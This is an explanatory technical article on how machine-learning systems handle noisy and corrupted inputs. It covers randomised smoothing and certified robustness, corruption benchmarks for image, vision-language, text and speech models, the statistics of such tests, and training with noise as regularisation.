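With a curved boundary, the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the classifier is right everywhere inside a ball around the image and wrong everywhere outside it. The length of Gaussian noise varies very little in high dimensions, so at σ = 0.1 a ball of radius 39.0 would contain about 99% of the noisy copies of our 224 × 224 image. The error rate is again 1%, but the nearest error is 39.0 away instead of 0.23. Conversely, a thin spike of errors could reach almost to the clean image and contain hardly any noisy copies.

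Fawzi and colleagues showed that their √d rule still holds approximately if the boundary curves gently enough. The curvature their proof allows shrinks as the number of inputs, d, grows, in proportion to 1/d for a single random direction. Their experiments suggest, but do not prove, that the boundaries of real networks are flat enough.

A weaker statement holds for every boundary. Ford and colleagues derive it from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how tightly a set can be enclosed under a normal distribution. If the error rate in noise is below 50%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(error rate) of an error. In the example with the ball, the clean image is far from any error, but its noisy copies have a length of about 38.8 and the errors begin at 39.0, so the typical gap is about 0.16, within the limit of 0.23.

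Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ for noisy images to be more than 5 units from an error. They also found that a group of earlier defences, which other researchers had already shown to be ineffective against attacks, did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing them with random noise would have been an easy way to spot a likely problem.

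A network that resists attacks does not always resist noise, however. Ford and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that its developers had trained to resist small changes to each pixel. In noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The attack-resistant network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but makes the decision boundary far from flat.

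### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use random noise as a defence. Instead of classifying an image once, their method classifies many copies of it, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is noise with standard deviation σ in every input

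If the top class has probability p, and p is above one half, g's answer provably stays the same for every change to x that is shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This length R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, it is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

The proof is short if f has a flat boundary. Suppose the image lies at distance t from the boundary. A noisy copy stays on the image's side unless the noise carries it more than t towards the boundary, so p = Φ(t/σ) and hence t = σΦ⁻¹(p). Changing the image by δ brings it closer to the boundary by at most ‖δ‖. As long as ‖δ‖ is less than t = σΦ⁻¹(p), more than half of the noisy copies therefore stay on the original side and the majority vote does not change.

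Real networks have curved boundaries, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the flat boundary is the worst case for the vote. Consider every classifier that gives the top class probability p at x. When the image moves by δ, the one whose vote falls the most is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ, and its vote falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, a change of length 0.3 therefore cannot reduce the vote below 87%, and it takes a change of at least 0.58 to reduce it to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about f, and the bound is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

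Cohen and colleagues' formula is the same as the one for the nearest error, since −Φ⁻¹(0.01) equals Φ⁻¹(0.99). For an ordinary network, the distance it gives is an estimate, which can be badly wrong if a thin spike of errors reaches close to the input, but for the smoothed classifier it is a lower limit, because few noisy copies fall inside such a spike and they have little influence on the vote. In a 224 × 224 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, and shifting all the noisy copies by 0.58 hardly changes which regions they cover.

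The simple formula treats all votes outside the top class as if they went to one rival. When they are scattered, a more general version certifies more:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.05, this formula gives 0.24 and the simpler one gives 0.06.

### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then another 100,000 to count how often that class appears. It uses the count to compute a lower confidence limit for p, which the true p exceeds with at least 99.9% probability. If the limit is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit); otherwise it abstains.

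Suppose the original classifier calls 99,000 of the 100,000 copies a toucan. The limit is then about 98.9%, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57 instead of 0.58. If it called 99 of only 100 copies a toucan, the observed share would be the same, but the limit would fall to 91% and the radius to 0.34. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 99.993%, so no radius can exceed about 3.8σ.

The guarantee is therefore statistical. For each image, the chance that the procedure returns too large a radius is at most 0.1%, so among 1,000 images we expect at most one such error. A user who only wants a prediction can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by altering an image so that the vote is almost evenly split, even if the change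 stays within the certified radius.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests a less cautious way to compute the confidence limits when there are many classes. The method accounts for only the classes that are plausible labels for an image, typically three to five, and needs no extra computation.

### Certified results on ImageNet

Researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images. They had trained the original classifier on noisy images because it would otherwise have classified few of the noisy copies correctly.

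| Radius r | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time, so 49% was a notable result, although the radius is small.

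Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised the figure at 0.5 to 71%. They cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, and then passed it to a standard classifier, without retraining either. The 71% is still below the 88.6% of ImageNet images that a classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gets right without smoothing.

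Cleaning every copy is slow. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, report that one of the more elaborate methods took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. They trained one network to give consistent answers for the clean and noisy versions of an image, so it needs no separate cleaning step. The network improved on Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, using an 85th of the computation.

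Cleaning can also introduce errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model can misestimate the noise, so the cleaned images differ systematically from those the classifier trained on. Training the classifier to handle this mismatch raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

#### How much noise to use

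The table also shows a trade-off. The certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, so a small σ cannot certify large radii, but a large σ hides the details that distinguish classes. More noise does not guarantee a larger radius either. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that a class that occupies a bounded or narrow region shrinks as σ grows and eventually vanishes. In the ball of radius 39.0, for example, the original classifier is right everywhere, but at σ = 0.25 almost every noisy copy of the clean image lands outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier gets even the clean image wrong.

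For such bounded regions, the largest certifiable radius also falls as the number of inputs grows. Cohen and colleagues argue that this need not be a problem for higher-resolution images, which tolerate more noise before becoming unrecognisable. Both can be right, because extra pixels in a photograph largely repeat their neighbours, a redundancy that extra inputs in an abstract region need not have.

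The best σ differs from image to image, but a classifier cannot just choose one for each input, because an attacker's change might alter the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solved this by smoothing the choice as well. One smoothed network picks σ and certifies a radius within which its choice stays the same. A second classifies the image with that σ and certifies a radius for the classification. The final radius is the smaller of the two. This takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing, and on ImageNet it gained 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These gains and those of Lei and colleagues come from separate comparisons, so they do not show which method is better.

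#### An approximation instead of samples

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula by treating the network as approximately linear around each image, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It measures the size of a change as the sum of the absolute changes to all values (the ℓ1 norm) instead of as Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, one version certified 86.1% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for a method from 2020.

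A curve that hardly falls between 0.5 and 3.0 would be a remarkable advance, but the result depends on local linearity, the same flat-boundary assumption that can fail for an ordinary network. The new figures are therefore comparable with sampled certificates only if the guarantee also covers the approximation error.

### What a certificate leaves out

Part of the reported progress may reflect the choice of measure. Many papers report the average certified radius over all test images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that labels every image a dog gives the same answer however much noise is added, so its certified radius on pictures of dogs is limited only by the number of noisy samples. The paper also found that existing training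 methods raised the average by making the classifier more robust on easy images, while making it less robust on hard ones. Certified accuracy at a stated radius is harder to inflate in this way.

A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays constant. The theorem applies to any input, including static. If a network calls nearly every noisy version of a meaningless image a toucan, smoothing will certify "toucan" with a large radius. Smoothing therefore doesn't prevent unfounded confidence far from the training data. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. They point out that practitioners have no clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much.

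The guarantee covers only changes of limited length, and everyday corruption is usually much longer. Brightening every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by a tenth of the full range, without clipping, is a change of length 38.8. A radius of 0.58 allows an even brightening of only about 0.4 of one brightness step. A smoothed classifier may still handle a brighter picture, a patch of fog or a camera that moved slightly, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

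## How is robustness to corrupted inputs tested?

Testers corrupt a clean test set by known amounts and compare the system's scores before and after. The result depends heavily on which corruptions they choose, how they combine the scores, and whether the system was trained on similar corruptions. A good score on one set of corruptions may therefore be a poor guide to performance on others.

### The common procedure

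A tester starts with examples that have known answers and played no part in training, and measures the clean score. The tester then chooses several kinds of corruption, fixes a few severities for each, applies them to the same examples and runs the system again. The basic result is

drop = clean score − corrupted score

Cohen and Gilmore (2026) use a typical method to make noisy images in *ConwayNet*. They scale every pixel value to between 0 and 1, add the noise, clip values outside that range, and round the result to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. Without clipping and rounding, the network would receive values that no image file contains. They use nine severities, up to pure noise, and test every network on the same corrupted images.

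When the noise in a test is random, the score depends partly on chance. Other researchers can reproduce the same noise by using the same seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. To measure how much the score depends on one noise pattern, researchers need to repeat the test with several seeds. If they are comparing training methods, they also need to train each network several times, because training involves chance too.

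The choice of test questions adds further uncertainty. Testers can reduce it with a paired comparison, which counts only the answers that changed between right and wrong. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 clean questions correctly and 680 of the noisy versions, because 30 answers became wrong and 10 became right. The standard error of the difference is about √(30 + 10), or 6.3 questions, so the 95% interval for the 2-point drop runs from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. If the tester treated the two sets of questions as unrelated, the margin would be about 4 points either way and the drop would look like chance.

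### ImageNet-C and its noise

Most current image tests of this kind derive from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet's validation images. It has 15 types of corruption in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), each at five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

Three of the corruptions are types of noise. Let x be a colour value between 0 and 1, and let clip() set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

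- Gaussian noise: x′ = clip(x + σε), where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution
- Shot noise: x′ = clip(N/λ), where N is a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean λx
- Impulse noise: x′ = 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and x otherwise

Gaussian noise, which occurs in low light, has the same spread everywhere in the picture. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in separate photons. Its standard deviation at a pixel of brightness x is √(x/λ), where λ is the average number of photons that a white pixel collects, so a smaller λ gives a noisier picture. For λ = 25, the standard deviation is 0.14 in a mid-grey area (x = 0.5) and 0.06 in a dark one (x = 0.1). Dark areas receive less noise, but it is larger in proportion to their brightness. Impulse noise leaves most values untouched and destroys the rest, as bit errors do.

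### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others at the same nominal severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each corruption, the corruption error (CE) is

CE = sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities / sum of AlexNet's error rates

Suppose a classifier gets 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the images wrong as the noise increases, and the reference model, AlexNet, gets 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% wrong. The corruption error is the first sum divided by the second, 250/395, or about 63%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure over all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% because it is the reference.

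A classifier can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error rate from every term. If the clean error rates in the example are 20% and 40%, the relative corruption error is (250 − 100)/(395 − 200), or 77%.

The two measures can rank networks differently. ResNet-50 is much more accurate than AlexNet and had an mCE of 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its accuracy fell slightly more from its clean-image level. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed between the two generations of network. The relative measure slightly disadvantages ResNet-50, since AlexNet already misclassified 43.5% of clean images and had less accuracy to lose. Larger networks did improve on both measures, with ResNeXt-101 scoring 62.2% on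 mCE and 80.1% on relative mCE.

### Vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) extended the ImageNet-C approach to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It tested eleven open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in 133 settings. These were 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven changes without a severity, such as turning the picture upside down. The test set had 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder collection of specialist questions with ten possible answers.

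Removing the images altogether lowered the average score of the nine models in the main comparison by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Models can evidently answer some MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone, which limits how much corrupting the images can affect their scores.

Resampling the image to a different resolution and stretching small regions of it caused the largest losses, up to 34 points on MMBench. Noise was rarely the most harmful corruption. The strongest shot noise lowered the Gemma model's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by an average of 5.1. Saxena and colleagues suggest that resampling and stretching disrupt the small square patches into which these models divide a picture, while noise and changes in brightness leave the spatial arrangement intact. They did not test this explanation directly.

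They also conclude that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty. On MMBench, the mildest setting of "glass blur", which imitates frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered them by 1.6. This comparison is weak evidence, because "mild" and "strong" are labels within each corruption and nobody matched them across corruptions. More surprisingly, the mildest glass blur did more harm than the strongest. This was true on both sets of questions when results were averaged over nine models, so the cause may be how the blur's settings are ordered as well as the models themselves.

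Some of the simple changes also alter the correct answer. Flipping pictures vertically lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. Mirroring changes which objects are on the left, and inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about colour. The scoring still uses the original answers, so a model can lose points for describing the altered picture correctly.

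The next table gives MMBench results for four of the models. A severe failure is a setting in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The mCE uses Gemma as the reference, and the last column divides each model's clean error rate by Gemma's.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest drop | Severe failures | mCE | Clean error relative to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 29.4 points | 3.8% of settings | 62.9% | 63% |
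| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 points | 4.5% | 78.2% | 79% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 30.5 points | 9.8% | 98.3% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 32.1 points | 8.3% | 100% | 100% |

The mCE nearly matches the last column, differing by at most about seven points for each of the nine models. It therefore adds little here to what clean accuracy shows, whereas the share of severe failures gives different information. By contrast, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 visual corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. Such conflicts are to be expected when one measure includes clean accuracy and another removes it.

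#### A larger model

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a noise test on GLM-5.3, a large open-weight language model to which the researchers added a component for reading images. Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.10 made no measurable difference to the model's score on MMMU-Pro. At that level the score was 0.35 points higher than on clean images, with a 95% interval from −1.50 to 2.20. In a separate run with wider intervals, the score fell by 5.6 points at σ = 0.25 and 9.4 points at σ = 0.50.

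At σ = 1.0, the score fell from 62.7% to 41.3%. Noise this strong turns about 62% of mid-grey values fully black or fully white. Some of the remaining score probably doesn't depend on the image, because random guessing gives about 10% on these questions and using the text alone can give considerably more.

#### Reading the same features in two ways

The measured loss in accuracy also depends on how the tester reads out the model's answer. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested the InternVL3 model on bird photographs with impulse noise added to 15% of each image. The accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 69.4% to 56.3%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 61.2% to 59.5%. A few answer options are easier to tell apart than a full list of bird species, so the model may have lost detail that the questions didn't require.

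This explanation does not fit every case. With Qwen2.5-VL on photographs of aircraft, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 points, while the linear classifier's accuracy fell by 5.3. A single figure for "robustness to noise" therefore needs to be reported with the task and the scoring method.

### Questions with altered wording and layout

For text, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 changes that should leave the right answer the same.

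| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Words | typing errors, dropped function words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Additions | a persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrases | different vocabulary, different syntax, free rewording |

Most of the changes in the first two groups are noise or corruption, while the other two groups test sensitivity to style. The typing-error setting is severe, since each word has a 50% chance of being selected for damage. The researchers protected equations and mathematical expressions, which partly avoids the problem of damaged numbers described earlier. They also had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered questions, and it found lost or changed information in only five.

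The main experiment used six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy on the original questions and the drop in percentage points for the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
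| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline drops, averaged across the four groups, are 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for GPT-5. These figures overstate the typical loss because they include only the worst change from each group. The average drop over all 15 changes is 1.5 points for Claude and 4.1 for GPT-5. The worst change for Claude was runs of extra spaces, which alter the tokens but not the letters. Typing errors lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3.

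The comparison between the two commercial models is weak. For the word-level changes, their 95% intervals overlap, running from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and on clean inputs it scored lower than Qwen3-4B, a very small model that scored 75.7%. The set-up evidently understates GPT-5's ability and may also misstate its sensitivity. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

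#### Splitting the variance

A model may answer a question wrongly because the question is hard or because of how somebody worded it. To separate these causes, Romanou and colleagues record Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, for every question and every version of it. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, then

Var(Y) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

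The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty. The second measures how often the model's answer to the same question changes between right and wrong, so it is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a test has four questions and the model answers two correctly in every version, one in half the versions and one in none. The average pᵢ is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. The second term is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or 0.0625. The brittleness score is therefore 27%, even though only one question is unstable.

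Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each version only once. A model that answers partly at random will sometimes change its answer even when the wording stays the same, and the shares include this random variation.

The brittleness score measures the share of variance that comes from wording, which is easy to mistake for a loss of accuracy. A model that answered 90% of each question's versions correctly would have a brittleness score of 100%, because the questions would not differ in difficulty. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to models having reached similar levels of knowledge. Guessing is another possible cause, at least on GPQA, whose graduate-level questions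 are hard for small models. Any change to the text can change a guess among four options.

#### Changed rankings

A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts any change of order, including swaps between models with almost equal scores, which happen easily.

Rank correlation measures how much the order of the models changed, with 1 meaning an identical order. For six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and moving the top model down to fourth place gives 0.66. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so they usually changed the order little. Quotation marks and line breaks at the ends of the text gave 0.67 and 0.63 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Changes this large are a serious problem for a leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on one fixed format.

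#### Combined changes, reasoning and code

Real messages often contain several faults at once. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in succession to MMLU questions, accuracy for Qwen3-8B fell by up to about 45%, far more than with any single change. The order of the two changes also affected accuracy.

They tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on the three most harmful word-level changes. The changes reduced accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and by 2.38 points with it, which is a small benefit from reasoning. The benefit almost disappears in relative terms, since the changes increased the number of wrong answers by about 35% without reasoning and 34% with it. In the much smaller GPT-5.4 comparison described earlier, reasoning seemed to make typing errors more harmful.

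Scores fell most sharply on HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied split words from the prompt into their code, such as "numbe r" for the variable "number", which made the programs invalid. This failure matters to users whose prompts contain such damage, but it is poor evidence about how well the models reason, because a stray space can change the meaning of code.

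### Speech at different noise levels

Speech researchers usually mix recorded noise into clean speech at several signal-to-noise ratios and measure the word error rate at each. If the speech has average power P_s and the noise P_n, they multiply the noise by

g = √(P_s / (P_n × 10^(SNR/10)))

before adding it. When speech and noise start with equal power, g is 0.1 for an SNR of 20 dB, 0.32 for 10 dB and 1 for 0 dB. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech research had long concentrated on everyday corruption such as street noise and wind, rather than on attacks. Aurora, a family of test sets that began in 2000, already included noise levels from 20 dB down to −5 dB in steps of 5.

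A curve of word error rate against noise level is much more useful than the average error rate. Suppose one recogniser has error rates of 5%, 6%, 8%, 20% and 60% as the noise increases, and another has 10%, 12%, 15%, 22% and 40%. Both average 19.8%, but the first is better for dictation in a quiet office and the second is better for calls from a building site.

Speech Robust Bench, by Shah, Noguero and colleagues (2024), has 114 test conditions. Besides added noise, they include echoing rooms, accents, distant microphones, digital processing and deliberate attacks. Larger models tended to be more robust. Robustness also differed between English and Spanish speech and between male and female speakers, which an average over all speakers would have hidden.

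Tests that mix noise into speech also miss most of the text that Whisper invents, which comes mainly from stretches without words. A test therefore needs recordings with long pauses and recordings with no speech. It also needs clear speech, so that a recogniser cannot do well by outputting nothing.

### Did the system train on the test?

Many developers train on altered copies of their examples, a method called data augmentation. If those alterations resemble the corruptions in the benchmark, the score will overestimate how well the system handles unfamiliar damage. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and asked researchers to disclose it when they did. They also supplied four extra corruptions for use during development, so that nobody would need to tune a system on the test corruptions.

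A test can overstate a network's robustness if its corruptions resemble the augmentations used in training, even when none are exact copies. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie measured how similarly different image changes affect a network's internal features. They found that augmentation helped most against corruptions that resembled it. Several recent augmentation methods did considerably worse on a new test they built from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

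The benchmark *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tests four models that find camouflaged animals in photographs on eight corruptions, including Gaussian noise with σ from 8 to 40 on the 0–255 scale. It scores them with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and the true outline and equals 1 for a perfect match. Sayem's own model kept 92.3% of its clean-image score on the corrupted images, compared with 87.7% for the best of the other three. But his model had trained on eight types of corruption, apparently the same eight as in the test, while the others used their published parameters without retraining. A version of his model without that training kept 86.5%, so its lead depended on training on corrupted images.

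Such training is reasonable if the developer knows what damage to expect. A wildlife camera will produce motion blur, and a model trained on motion blur should work better there. The 92.3% is then a fair estimate for those eight corruptions, but not for others. Cohen and Gilmore made sure that no training augmentation matched a corruption they tested. Their training included changes to brightness and contrast, which are also corruptions in a standard benchmark, so they left those corruptions out of the test.

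### Do artificial corruptions predict real ones?

A program can easily add fog to a million photographs, but real fog also changes the light, the traffic and what people choose to photograph. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that were more robust to artificial corruption were often little or no more robust to natural differences between datasets, such as those in newly collected photographs or video frames.

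Taori and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness, which removes the influence of clean accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − accuracy expected from the clean score

The expected accuracy on new photographs comes from a trend fitted to ordinary models. Better models normally do better on new photographs too, so only accuracy above the trend counts as extra robustness. Most techniques produced no such gain. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but did not close the gap.

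Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) that the answer depends on the kind of shift. They collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and found that methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with these. Some augmentation methods also improved accuracy on drawings and other renderings of familiar objects, but no method helped with every shift they tested. The two papers are compatible, because accuracy under an artificial corruption can predict accuracy under its natural counterpart without predicting much about a new camera, a new country or an unfamiliar kind of object.

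### Rare failures

An average score over many corruptions can be high even if one of them makes the system useless. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the largest drop and the share of severe failures. On MMBench, most mild corruptions lowered their models' scores by a point or less, while a few resampling settings lowered them by 20 or 30. A developer whose software resizes every image before the model receives it needs to know about those settings.

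A maximum is biased upward because the largest of many uncertain measurements is likely to be one that chance has inflated. Suppose a corruption does no harm on average but randomly flips a tenth of the 532 MMMU-Pro results between right and wrong. The standard error of the drop is then √(0.1/532), or 1.4 points, and the largest of 133 independent drops would be about 3.6 points by chance alone. That could explain much of the 5.6-point maximum for the Molmo2 models on MMMU-Pro, but none of the 30-point losses on MMBench. Retesting the worst settings with new questions and new noise would remove most of this bias.

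Combining several measures in one index can still hide how a model fails. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) averages the loss of accuracy with three other quantities, including a fall in the variety of a model's answers. Checking variety helps because a model that picks option A for every blurred picture can get a quarter of four-option questions right. But a reader can't tell from the average alone whether a model always picks A or makes scattered mistakes.

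Detecting very rare failures takes many test cases. If a system passes all n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For the 869 MMBench questions, that limit is about one failure in 290, which would be far too many for a camera that takes thousands of pictures a day.

Multiple-choice benchmarks cannot detect most spurious behaviour. They record only which option the model chose, so a model that describes a person who is not in the picture still gets full marks if it chooses the correct answer. For systems that write freely, testers have to examine the text itself.

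Researchers can also add noise to a network's weights or internal activations, for example to imitate imprecise hardware, but this tests robustness to internal errors rather than to corrupted inputs.

### Legal and technical standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The article doesn't specify which corruptions to test or what score is enough to pass, but it requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks.

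These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. The corruption benchmarks in this section are mainly statistical. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Both parts are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. Neither sets a passing score, so developers must decide which corruptions matter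 and how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

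## Does training on noisy inputs make a system more robust?

Training on noisy inputs usually makes a system more robust to the noise it trained on, and sometimes to other corruptions too. How far the benefit extends depends on the strength of the noise and the rest of the training data. Training on noise can also have side effects. For example, a speech recogniser may learn to produce less text from noise but get worse at transcribing real speech.

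### Why noise makes the learned function smoother

Suppose a network computes a single number f(x) from an input x, and training minimises the squared error (f(x) − y)², where y is the right answer. Now add random noise ε to the input, with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of its values. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ∇f · ε + ½ εᵀHε

Here ∇f is the gradient, which lists how fast f changes with each input value, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Squaring the error, averaging over the noise and keeping terms up to σ² gives

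average error ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) × (sum of the diagonal of H)

The middle term is a penalty on steep functions. The last term is awkward because it can be negative without limit, so an algorithm that minimised this formula directly could go badly wrong. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that training can do without it. With enough data and a flexible network, the best f(x) differs from the average y for that input only by an amount of order σ². The last term then averages to something of order σ⁴, which is negligible for small noise. This leaves

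average error ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f‖²

Training with a little noise favours functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Adding a penalty to the error to favour such functions is called regularisation. Bishop suggested minimising the penalised error directly instead of adding noise, and in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) he recommended this approach for most practical applications.

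For a linear function f(x) = w · x + b, the second derivatives are zero and the gradient is w everywhere. The formula is then exact for noise of any size:

average error = (w · x + b − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

For a linear model trained to minimise squared error, adding random noise to the inputs has the same effect, on average, as ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. Suppose that y = 2x, that the inputs average zero and that their average square is 1. Training without noise gives a weight of w = 2. Training with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 gives w = 2/(1 + σ²), or 1.6. The average squared error on noisy inputs falls from 1.00 to 0.80, but the error on clean inputs rises from zero to 0.16.

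Training with noise also changes how a system uses redundant inputs. Suppose the system receives two copies of x, each with its own noise. Without noise in training, any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including 10 and −8, which would greatly amplify any noise in later inputs. Training with σ = 0.5 gives both inputs a weight of 0.89, so their noise partly averages out and the error on noisy inputs falls to 0.44.

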